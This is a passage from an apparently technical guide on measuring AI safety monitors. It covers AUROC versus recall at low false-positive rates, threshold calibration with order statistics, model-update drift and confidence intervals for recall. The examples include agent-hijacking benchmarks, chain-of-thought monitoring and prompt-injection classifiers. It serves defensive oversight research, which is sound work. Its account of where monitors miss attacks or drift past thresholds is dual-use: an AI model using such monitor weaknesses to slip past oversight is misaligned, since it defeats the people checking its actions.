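Small differences in AUROC also came with large differences in recall. On the high-stakes inputs, a monitor that read only the text had an AUROC of 0.940, less than 0.02 below the combined monitor. Its recall was 38%, compared with 64% for the combined monitor, with both FPRs under 1%. AUROC ranked the two monitors correctly, but someone relying on it might have decided that the improvement was too small to justify the extra work of reading activations.

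Gao's most extreme result comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the agent received such an instruction and predicted whether the agent would follow it. A version that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but it detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting and 4 at the 10% setting. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts and the detection figures over cases of up to ten attempts each. The test also had fewer than the 40 positive cases Gao required in advance, and Gao labels it as having too little support. Thresholds also carried over poorly from calibration to test on this benchmark, which is a separate problem from ranking. The result shows that a high AUROC and zero recall can occur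 together, but not how often they do.

In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, two monitors with nearly the same AUROC would have produced very different numbers of false alarms to review. Both used AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. On AgentDojo, the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the prompt's own rule for raising an alarm, the Llama monitor flagged 90.0% of hijacked trajectories and 17.3% of harmless ones, while the Claude monitor flagged 88.3% and 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 9.6% for the Llama monitor and 32% for the Claude monitor.

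A developer who relies on AUROC can also choose the wrong design. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are better at detecting unsafe text, and answers that a source document doesn't support, if they reason before classifying. Reasoning tended to raise accuracy and AUROC, but it usually lowered recall at an FPR of 1%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, average recall at that FPR was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

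To find the cause, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the model after each word fragment of its reasoning and measured the probability it gave to "unsafe". For one harmless text, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average over the false alarms rose steadily in every setting they examined. After reasoning, the harmless texts that the model misclassified therefore scored as high as the texts that really were unsafe, and a stricter threshold could not separate the two.

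They also compared two ways of obtaining a score: reading the probability that the model gives to the word "unsafe", and asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, much as the SHADE-Arena monitor prompt does. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B without its reasoning step, recall at 1% FPR was 30.6% with the first method and 10.0% with the second. On several datasets, the second method gave a recall of zero. The two methods ranked the texts similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, but stated confidence comes in coarse steps, and a threshold cannot separate texts that have the same score.

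Reasoning sometimes improved recall at a low FPR. On one set of questions about COVID-19, where QwQ-32B already made few false alarms, recall at 1% FPR was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two methods raised it to 79.2%, and on the other unsupported-answer datasets the average generally did as well as the better method. All of these tests used short texts rather than agent trajectories, and the models are now old, so a newer monitor may behave differently. A developer would have to check its recall at the highest FPR they can tolerate.

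### G-mean squared

Work on reading a model's chain of thought often uses another summary, g-mean². Guan and colleagues introduced it in an earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In its simplest form it is

g-mean² = recall × specificity,

where specificity is the share of negatives that the monitor leaves alone, or 1 − FPR. A monitor that never alarms scores 0, and so does one that always alarms. One that flags at random can score at most 0.25.

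G-mean² is meant more for comparing the models under observation than for comparing monitors. Guan and colleagues use it to track how readable a model's reasoning is over time and at different levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI reports it in the documents published with new models. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models and used g-mean² to compare checkpoints, keeping the monitor the same. For one model, the best average score was 0.63 when the training data included instruction-following exercises and 0.54 when it did not.

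Many of these tests insert a hint that points to a wrong answer and check whether the monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the hint influenced the answer. This makes recall harder to define, because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer by coincidence. Xiong and colleagues adjust for this. If a model gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 15% of runs without it, the hint accounts for 45 of the 60 percentage points, or 75% of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags 60% of all the hinted answers, its estimated recall is 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%. The estimate is capped at 100%, and it is generous because it assumes that the hint caused every flagged answer.

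Specificity in this version is the geometric mean of two rates, one from runs without the hint and one from runs in which the model saw the hint but ignored it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that this prevents a monitor from scoring well merely by not flagging runs without the hint. If the two rates are 95% and 90%, their geometric mean is 92.5%, and with a sensitivity of 80%, g-mean² is 0.80 × 0.925 = 0.74.

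A metric that includes specificity, such as g-mean², accounts for false alarms, which recall alone does not. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared explicit nudges with implicit ones. In one setting, the monitor's recall was 11 points higher for explicit nudges, but g-mean² was only 0.01 higher because the monitor also raised more false alarms.

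A high g-mean² is nevertheless compatible with an FPR that no review team could handle. A monitor with 95% recall and 95% specificity scores 0.90. In the invented company it would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day for five people who can read 100 trajectories. The company's affordable two-stage monitor scores only 0.70. The first-stage monitor from the original test shows the same pattern across its thresholds:

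| Threshold | Recall | FPR | G-mean² | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.300 | 100 |
| 85 | 55% | 0.5% | 0.547 | 500 |
| 70 | 75% | 2% | 0.735 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 87.5% | 9% | 0.796 | 9,000 |
| 30 | 95% | 30% | 0.665 | 30,000 |

The threshold with the highest g-mean² would require a team 90 times the size of the company's. This happens because specificity hardly changes in the range that matters for review. Cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% removes 90% of false alarms but raises specificity only from 99% to 99.9%. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, found specificity at or near 1 for every model it tested, so the differences in g-mean² came mostly from recall.

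Balanced accuracy, the plain average of recall and specificity, has the same weakness and also peaks at a threshold of 50 in the table. *OwlSight* (2026), which trains chain-of-thought monitors, sets its thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy and then reports g-mean². This is a sensible way to compare monitors on a benchmark, but it treats positives and negatives as if they were equally common, so the resulting threshold is unsuitable for traffic where misbehaviour is rare.

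### The case for AUROC

AUROC is still useful, especially early on, when a developer doesn't yet know how much traffic there will be or how many people will review it. Like recall and FPR, AUROC does not depend on the base rate, and a random monitor scores 0.5 on any test set. McDermott and colleagues recommend it for comparing models when nobody has decided how they will be used, because there is then no reason to favour one threshold over another. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, AUROC ranked three detectors in the same order as their precision at a 2% attack rate would have. Their AUROCs were 0.830, 0.879 and 0.936, and their precisions would have been 5.4%, 7.6% and 23.8%.

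AUROC also uses all the data, whereas recall at an FPR of 0.1% depends heavily on a few extreme negatives. In the company's test, one negative scored above 95 and four more scored between 85 and 95. If the company had happened not to collect those four, it could have lowered the threshold to 85, still flagged only about 0.1% of negatives, and measured a recall of 55% instead of 30%. AUROC would have changed by less than 0.004.

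AUROC's advantage in small samples is partly an effect of its scale. Take the monitor above with s = 1 and a test with 40 positives and 1,000 negatives. From one such test to another, AUROC would typically vary by about 1.6 percentage points, and recall at a fixed threshold of 3.09 by about 6.6 points. But among monitors of this shape, a difference of 1.6 points in AUROC corresponds to a difference of about 8 points in recall at that threshold. AUROC's real advantage is that it doesn't depend on a threshold set using a handful of negatives.

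AUROC depends on the test set, even though it doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.90 on a test set whose negatives are all tricky. If a developer adds nine obviously harmless trajectories for each tricky one, and the monitor scores every positive above all of them, AUROC rises to 0.99 without any change to the monitor.

### Precision-recall area and partial AUROC

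Two other summaries put more weight on high scores. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. Precision is the share of units scoring at or above the threshold that are positives. The area under the curve (AUPRC) is the average of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at each positive's score in turn.

McDermott and colleagues proved how AUPRC differs from AUROC. Consider a monitor that scores 40 positives and 1,000 negatives and ranks one positive just below a negative. When a developer swaps the two, AUROC rises by 0.000025 wherever they are in the ranking. AUPRC rises by 0.0125 if they were the top two items, and by about 0.00001 if the positive was the lowest-ranked one, with 301 negatives above it. Since reviewers see only the top of the ranking, AUPRC seems a natural choice for a monitor.

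McDermott and colleagues dispute the common claim that AUPRC is the better metric when positives are rare, which they found in 424 papers, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes are more serious. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are serious and fairness between groups is not a concern, and AUROC where misses are serious. Neither recommendation fits AI monitoring well. Misses are serious there, but the recommendation of AUROC depends on the user responding with a low threshold, which the audit budget rules out.

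Their other objection is that AUPRC favours groups in which positives are common. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positives. They repeatedly generated a few random reshufflings of the scores and kept the one that most improved the metric. Using AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while using AUPRC improved it within the first group and worsened it within the second. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, and there was a mild effect in the expected direction where the rates differed more. For a monitor, the groups might be kinds of work. If cheating on tests is much more common than data theft, a developer who selects monitors by AUPRC could choose one that is better at finding cheating but worse at finding theft.

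AUPRC also changes with the base rate, so a figure from a test set with 4% positives means little for traffic with 0.01%. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recalculate it for a chosen attack rate. Their logistic regression scored 0.52 at an attack rate of 10% and 0.16 at 1%. But the recalculated area is still an average over thresholds. At a 2% attack rate, it was 0.232 for the logistic regression and 0.089 for AlignmentCheck with Llama, yet at thresholds where both caught 77% of attacks, AlignmentCheck had slightly higher precision (8.3% against 7.6%).

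Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR. Dividing it by that limit gives the average recall over the range. This excludes thresholds nobody would use, if the limit is close to the highest FPR the reviewers can handle. With a limit of 10%, the company's first-stage monitor has an average recall of about 77%, although its recall at an FPR of 0.1% is only 30%. A limit of 0.1% would match the reviewers' capacity, but the result would again depend on one or two negatives.

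Gao trained the refusal monitor to maximise partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10%. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR on the test data fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by full AUROC would have rejected the better monitor. When Gao tried the same approach for the 5% setting, recall fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao ran both exploratory trials after seeing the test results, so they are weak evidence for training monitors to maximise partial AUROC.

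A company that knows its budget has less need for any area-under-the-curve metric. The hypothetical company can compare monitors by their recall at an FPR of 0.093%. Before it has collected enough negatives to measure recall at that FPR, it can use AUROC to discard weak candidates.

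## Setting the alarm threshold from benign data

The invented company's reviewers can handle a false-positive rate of about 0.093%, so the company now has to find the alarm threshold that produces that rate. It needs only negatives for this, but they must be separate from the ones it later uses to test the monitor.

The obvious method is to score some negatives and set the threshold so that the permitted share of them lies above it. With 1,000 negatives and a target of 0.1%, the threshold goes at the second-highest score, so that exactly one negative exceeds it. This makes the FPR on those 1,000 negatives 0.1%, regardless of how good the monitor is. The true FPR is usually higher. On average, 1,000 random scores divide the population they came from into 1,001 equal parts, two of which lie above the second-highest score. The true FPR therefore averages 0.2%, and it exceeds 0.1% about 74% of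 the time.

Reusing these negatives in the test also inflates recall. One monitor in the previous section has normally distributed positive and negative scores, both with a standard deviation of 1. Its recall at a true FPR of 0.1% is 22%. If the threshold is set at the second-highest score among 1,000 negatives, the true FPR in a typical test is about 0.17% and the recall is about 27%. A developer who measures the FPR on the same negatives will report 27% as the recall at an FPR of 0.1%.

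More data removes most of the bias, but the true FPR still depends on which sample was drawn. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets with about 500 negatives each and used the obvious method with a target FPR of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five parts of the data, did no better.

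A developer therefore needs three datasets: one to build the monitor, one to set its threshold (the calibration set) and one to test it. These sets must not share examples. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in the published test set for the refusal task also appeared in its training set, and that 52 of these were in the part used for calibration. Removing the 207 hardly changed the results in this case.

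### The order-statistic method

A method from Neyman-Pearson classification limits the risk that an unlucky sample of benign data leads to a bad threshold. This branch of statistics caps one kind of error and minimises the other. Tong and colleagues developed the method for any classifier that produces a score, and Gao applies it to activation probes.

Let α be the highest FPR the company can accept, and let δ, here 5%, be the risk it will take of exceeding α. The company scores m independent negatives and takes the r-th highest score, T, as a candidate threshold, with an alarm for any trajectory that scores strictly above T. The true FPR, q, is the share of all harmless traffic that scores above T.

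The company can't observe q, but it knows how q varies from one calibration set to the next. For each of the m negatives, some share of harmless traffic scores higher. If no two scores are equal, these m shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like, and q is the r-th smallest. It therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1, whose average is r / (m + 1).

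The risk that q exceeds α can also be found by counting. It happens when fewer than r of the m negatives fall in the highest-scoring share α of harmless traffic, so

Pr(q > α) = sum over j from 0 to r − 1 of C(m, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(m − j),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. The company takes the largest r for which this probability is at most δ, because a larger r means a lower threshold and more recall. If even r = 1 is too risky, it should refuse to set a threshold.

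The minimum number of negatives follows from r = 1. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^m, which is the probability that none of the m negatives falls in the top α. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The sign turns round because log(1 − α) is negative. At 95% confidence, the minimum is as follows:

| Highest acceptable FPR | Minimum number of negatives |
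|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.093% | 3,220 |

For small rates, the minimum is about 3/α. Data used to train the monitor doesn't count towards it. According to *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), the guarantee doesn't require any particular amount of training data, although more may improve the scores and so reduce misses.

The company has only 1,000 negatives. If it set the threshold at their highest score, the true FPR would still have a 39% chance of exceeding 0.093%, so it can't set a threshold for that rate. The lowest FPR it could guarantee is 0.3%, about three times what its reviewers can handle. With 3,220 negatives, it could use the highest score, but that threshold is cautious, with an average FPR of 0.031%. Two thirds of the time available for false alarms would go unused, and recall would be lower than it could be. With 30,000 negatives,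 the company could use the 20th-highest score, which has an average FPR of 0.067%.

Gao could not guarantee the target FPRs of 5% and 10% in an experiment with ST-WebAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work in a web browser. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but the calibration set contained only 23 independent negatives, too few to guarantee an FPR below about 12%. In such cases, Gao's procedure sets the threshold at infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Its measured FPR is then zero, but Gao doesn't count this as a success. The shortage of independent negatives is easy to overlook if one counts steps, because the test part of the same experiment had 2,237 recorded points before an action, but these came from only 28 templates with a negative outcome.

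### Tied scores

The argument above assumed that no two scores are equal, but a language-model monitor that answers on a short scale constantly produces ties. The guarantee still holds if the alarm rule is strict, meaning that units scoring exactly T don't raise an alarm, because ties can then only make the true FPR lower than calculated. The strict rule also lowers recall, because it misses misbehaviour that scores exactly T.

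Suppose that the company's monitor scores only in multiples of ten. Of 30,000 negatives, 8 score 100 and 60 score 90, so the 20th-highest score is 90. Under the strict rule, only scores of 100 raise an alarm, and the company gets about 27 false alarms a day. If scores of 90 also raised an alarm, it would get about 227. No threshold gives a number in between. If 30 negatives had scored 100, the strict rule would never raise an alarm. The company could break the ties by adding a tiny random number to every score, both in calibration and in use, which in effect sends a random selection of the 90s to reviewers. Getting finer scores from the model would be better, because they would separate the 90s by how suspicious they are.

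Missing scores can create ties too. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studied monitors that reason before they answer. If the reasoning uses up the limit on tokens (word fragments), the reply is empty and the software may record a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three reasoning models returned no valid score in 100 attempts each. For OpenAI's o3, half of the replies to harmless prompts were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix needed a limit of 117 to reach the same rate. At a limit between the two, a calibration set of harmless prompts could look mostly normal while most positives received the default score. The harmful prompts also differed in length, so Leong can't say whether harmfulness caused the difference.

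### Positives among the benign data

The company can most easily get negatives from its own traffic, which is nearly all harmless. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, though, a set of 3,220 trajectories has a 27% chance of containing at least one positive. If that positive gets the highest score, the company will set its threshold there. Undetected positives push the threshold up, which reduces recall but doesn't endanger the review budget.

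The effect of these positives depends on how common they are compared with the target FPR. In 30,000 trajectories the company would expect 3 positives. If two of them were among the top 20, its threshold would be the 18th-highest negative instead of the 20th, which is a small loss. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be 30 positives. About 21 of them would score above the correct threshold, so the company's threshold would be much too high.

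*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports an experiment that creates this problem deliberately. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of 1,000 supposedly benign reference prompts. When ten of them were harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the threshold was above every benign prompt's score, and the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the order-statistic method for mislabelled data, which generally allows a lower threshold. The company could also have people read the 50 highest-scoring trajectories in its calibration set and remove the real positives, which would take its team half a day. Positives further down don't affect the threshold. The reviewers would need to keep harmless trajectories that merely look bad, because removing them would lower the threshold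 and produce more false alarms than planned.

### Extrapolating to very low false-positive rates

A developer with too few negatives can fit a curve to the scores and read the threshold from the curve. Suppose that a monitor's scores for harmless trajectories are normally distributed. The developer estimates their mean and standard deviation from 1,000 negatives and sets the threshold 3.11 standard deviations above the mean, a level that 0.093% of a normal distribution exceeds. In about 95% of such attempts, the true FPR will be between 0.06% and 0.15%. With the same data, the order-statistic method cannot guarantee an FPR below 0.3%. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the tail is normal.

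Suppose that 1% of harmless trajectories are security tests ordered by customers, and that their scores are also normally distributed but centred three standard deviations higher. The fitted mean and standard deviation barely change. At the fitted threshold, the true FPR is about 0.44%, or 440 false alarms a day instead of 93. The 1,000 negatives would contain only about ten of these tests, and a chart of the scores would look normally distributed almost everywhere.

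The binormal ROC model extends the same assumption to positives. If both groups have normal scores, possibly after a transformation that preserves their order, then

recall = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(FPR)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into the corresponding normal score, a is the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the positives, and b is the negatives' standard deviation divided by the positives'. The ROC curve becomes a straight line when both axes use Φ⁻¹. A developer can therefore fit the line at moderate FPRs, where there is plenty of data, and extend it to low ones.

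The invented first-stage monitor from earlier had recalls of 75%, 87.5% and 95% at FPRs of 2%, 9% and 30%. A line fitted to these three points on normal axes predicts a recall of 51% at an FPR of 0.1%. A line on logit axes, which use the logarithm of the odds, fits the points about as well, within one percentage point of each, but predicts 32%. The company's own measurement at 0.1% was 30%, which depended on a single negative. Because these figures are invented, they can't show which model suits real monitors, but they show that two models can fit the data about equally well and still predict very different recalls at the FPR the company needs. Gao cites recent work from Redwood Research that models monitors' curves on logit axes, but abstains rather than extrapolating.

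Real scores often have heavier tails than a normal distribution. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found that, in eight of nine tests of frozen probes on updated models, the top 1% of benign scores began higher than a normal distribution would predict, so a normal fit would have set a 1% threshold too low. The error could well be larger at 0.1%.

The company could also collect more of the data that matters. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways to estimate how often a language model produces a very rare output. Extrapolating from the model's internals did better than sampling and counting, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling draws extra cases from the kinds of input most likely to produce the rare output, then weights them down to their true frequency. The company could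 similarly score several thousand customer security tests and weight them by their real share of traffic. It would still need enough ordinary trajectories to put an upper limit on how much they add to the false alarm rate.

### When calibration data and traffic differ

The guarantee accounts only for chance variation in which negatives are drawn for calibration. It assumes that later negatives come from the same distribution, and Gao's results show what can happen when they don't. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with instructions planted in tool outputs, Gao had 100 calibration negatives and set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, for a target FPR of 10%. The method guaranteed an FPR of at most 8.9% with 95% confidence. But the activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 test negatives (18.7%). A monitor that didn't use activations and one that combined both kinds of input each flagged 15 (20.0%).

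If the two sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Gao had kept the user tasks in the two sets separate, and a threshold that suited one group of tasks apparently didn't suit the other. On the high-stakes and refusal tasks, the same procedure gave the activation monitor FPRs of 2.0% and 8.7%, both below 10%.

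The FPR can also be acceptable overall but high in one kind of work. In the AgentDojo test at the 5% setting, the monitor without activations raised two false alarms, an FPR of 2.7%. Both were in tasks that used Slack, where the FPR was 14.3%. In the invented company, a few customers could similarly produce most of the false alarms.

### After a model update

A threshold can also stop working because the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found this for probes whose thresholds were set to flag 1% of benign prompts, in 18 before-and-after comparisons using 16 updates between public models. In one group of nine comparisons, mostly updates from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, the FPR at least doubled in eight. In the other nine, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, it at least doubled in two and fell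 by more than half in one.

The largest increase in FPR, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B v0.1 replaced the base model. AUROC fell by less than 0.006. A similar increase would give the company about 1,400 false alarms a day. In the one case where the FPR fell, recall also fell, from 74% to 37%, and AUROC again barely changed.

If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change because the scores keep their order, but more negatives cross the old threshold. The FPR grows by a larger factor when it starts lower. For normally distributed scores, a rise of half a standard deviation increases the FPR from 5% to 12.6%, from 1% to 3.4%, and from 0.1% to 0.48%. In the study, five of the eleven thresholds that failed at the 1% target stayed within a factor of two of the target when it was 5%. The study did not test targets as low as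 the company's.

The second group is probably closer to what a company with a live monitor would do, so the eight failures out of nine shouldn't be read as a typical rate. The groups also differed in how the model received its prompts, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the kind of update.

The study compared several checks that need no new labels. It applied them to 156 combinations of update, data set and model layer from the first group, and called a combination damaged if the FPR had at least doubled or at least halved:

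| Check after the update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or is now below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| FPR ratio estimated from the mean and spread of benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| FPR recounted on stored benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for any change in benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, caught the most damage. It also raised an alarm for nearly half of the harmless updates, because many scores can move without affecting the threshold. The 156 combinations come from only seven updates, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 156 independent cases.

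Recalculating the threshold from the new scores of 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the average FPR to within 2% of its target in all nine cases in the first group. Recalculating doesn't necessarily restore recall. After the Mistral update, recall at the recalculated threshold was 35%, compared with 40% before.

After an update, the invented company could rescore its 30,000 calibration trajectories, which would take less than a third as much monitoring as it does in a day. This would be enough if only the monitor had changed. If the agent had changed, the stored trajectories would no longer represent its harmless behaviour, and the company would need new ones.

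### Recalibrating during use

Traffic also changes between updates, as customers bring new kinds of work. Leong tested whether a program could detect such changes from the scores alone. The program compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference, again using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests. In 86.8% of 800 runs with four safety classifiers, the program detected the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream that had no change. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

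These changes were easy to detect because the new prompts were mostly harmful and completely replaced the harmless ones. When Leong used more varied harmless traffic, the detector's own false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold unless the detector was recalibrated on such traffic. This method may also miss changes that are small but matter to the company. If the FPR rises from 0.1% to 1.5% and nothing else changes, the cumulative distribution of scores moves by 1.4 percentage points. By chance alone, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples of 200 scores is about 9 points. The company would notice the rise in FPR much sooner by counting its daily alarms.

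Adjusting the threshold automatically is riskier than detecting a change. One method resets the threshold so that it always flags the same share of live traffic. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, this kept the FPR near its target across an update when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%. The method raised the threshold because it did not distinguish the additional attacks from a change in normal traffic.

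Leong tried instead to correct for the change by giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new traffic, using a second classifier to estimate the resemblance. For three of the four safety classifiers, this second classifier separated old and new traffic perfectly, so every old example received the minimum weight and the correction had little or no effect. Compressing the data to 32 dimensions beforehand helped in the one kind of change where Leong measured it. But the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so we can learn little from this about setting a threshold for harmless traffic whose contents have changed.

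## Estimating recall from few positives

The invented company has fixed its threshold and can now measure recall properly. Its red team's new attack templates have produced 200 positives that nobody used to build the monitor or set the threshold. The two-stage monitor flags 140 of them, so test-set recall is 70%. We assume for now that the 200 cases are independent, although cases from the same template usually aren't.

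If population recall is p, the monitor has a probability p of flagging a randomly drawn positive. Some positives may be almost certain catches and others hopeless, but this doesn't matter as long as the company draws them at random. The number flagged, X, then follows a binomial distribution:

Pr(X = x) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x),

where n is the number of positives. The observed share x/n has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a recall of 70%, that is 7.2 percentage points with 40 positives and 3.2 points with 200. The formula requires a threshold that doesn't depend on these positives. If the company had tried several thresholds on them and kept a favourable one, the result would not be binomial.

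### Four intervals for a proportion

Four common methods turn a count into a 95% interval. Let p̂ be the observed share x/n, and let z be 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

- The Wald interval is p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It treats p̂ as normally distributed and estimates the standard deviation from p̂ itself.
- The Wilson interval is (p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n). It contains every value of p that lies within z standard deviations of p̂, with the standard deviation calculated from that p instead of from p̂.
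- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the recall at which x or more catches would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the recall at which x or fewer would. These are the 2.5% point of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution and the 97.5% point of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution.
- The Beta posterior interval assumes that before the test every recall from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. After the test, recall has a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

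| Flagged | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 of 200 | 63.6–76.4% | 63.3–75.9% | 63.1–76.3% | 63.3–75.9% |
| 28 of 40 | 55.8–84.2% | 54.6–81.9% | 53.5–83.4% | 54.5–82.0% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4–104.6% | 76.4–99.1% | 75.1–99.9% | 76.2–98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 83.9–100% | 83.2–100% | 83.9–99.9% |

The choice of interval method hardly affects the company's result, and the company can report a recall of 70% with an interval from about 63% to 76%. The Wald interval is unreliable when there are few positives or recall is near 100%. After 19 catches out of 20 it extends above 100%, and after 20 out of 20 it has zero width.

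An interval method's coverage, the share of repeated tests in which its intervals contain the true recall, can't be exactly 95% for every recall because the number of catches is always a whole number. The binomial formula gives these values:

| True recall | Positives | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 93.0% | 94.4% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 40 | 91.4% | 94.3% | 97.0% | 94.3% |
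| 95% | 20 | 63.9% | 92.5% | 98.4% | 92.5% |

In the last row, the monitor catches all 20 positives in 36% of tests. In those tests, the Wald interval contains only the value 100%, so it excludes the true recall.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same pattern across many recalls. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the Wald interval for large samples.) They simulated 80,000 test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 cases, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Even with 100 cases, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Beta posterior intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. They recommend Wilson or Beta posterior intervals. They note that the Wald interval works for benchmarks with thousands of cases, but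 that the other two are about as easy to compute and no worse there.

The Wilson interval is a good default for reporting recall at a fixed threshold. Clopper-Pearson is better for claiming that recall is at least some value, because its coverage never falls below 95%, while Wilson's can at some values of the true recall. The Wald formula is still useful for planning a test.

The Beta posterior is most useful for quantities calculated from several rates. Suppose the company also runs the monitor on 100,000 fresh negatives, and the monitor flags 93. The company can then draw thousands of pairs of plausible values, with recall from Beta(141, 61) and FPR from Beta(94, 99,908), and calculate the precision for each pair at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The middle 95% of the results runs from about 5.6% to 8.5%. Bowyer and colleagues use a similar method for the F1 score, which is not a simple average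 and so has no Wald interval of its own.

### All caught or none caught

A monitor with recall p catches all of 20 positives with probability p^20, which is 5% when p is 86.1%. After a perfect result, the company could therefore claim a recall above 86% with one-sided 95% confidence. A monitor with a recall of 85% would get a perfect score in about one test in 26. The two-sided exact 95% interval starts lower, at 83%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. In general, catching all n positives gives a one-sided lower bound of 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 1 − 3/n.

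The same reasoning applies when a monitor catches nothing. In Gao's AgentDojo test, one version of the activation monitor detected none of 38 positives at the 5% setting. The upper end of the two-sided exact interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/38), or about 9%, so the monitor's recall on such cases may be above zero but is almost certainly too low to be useful.

The ordinary bootstrap fails in both situations. It simulates collecting new data by drawing n cases at random, with replacement, from the n available. It does this thousands of times, calculates recall for each resample, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the monitor caught all 20 positives, every resample has a recall of 100%, so the interval has zero width however many resamples are drawn. If it caught 19 of 20, the bootstrap interval runs from 85% to 100%, but the exact interval extends down to 75%.

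The problem also affects published intervals where catches or misses are few. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released classifiers for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that an application gives to a language model). One classifier missed 4 of 396 jailbreak prompts. The bootstrap interval for its miss rate was 0.3% to 2.0%, while the Wilson interval is 0.4% to 2.6%. Another classifier caught only 11 of 210 injections hidden in documents. When Biswas ran the injections against a language model, 3 of those 11 worked. The bootstrap interval for that success rate began at 0%, although the true rate cannot be zero once three attacks have worked. The Wilson interval is 10% to 57%.

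Biswas doesn't report severity, the study's main measure, for classifiers that missed fewer than ten attacks. Severity is a classifier's average confidence that the attacks it missed were harmless. The classifier with 4 misses therefore has a miss rate but no severity figure. This is sensible, because the miss rate is a share of 396 attacks, while severity would be an average over only 4.

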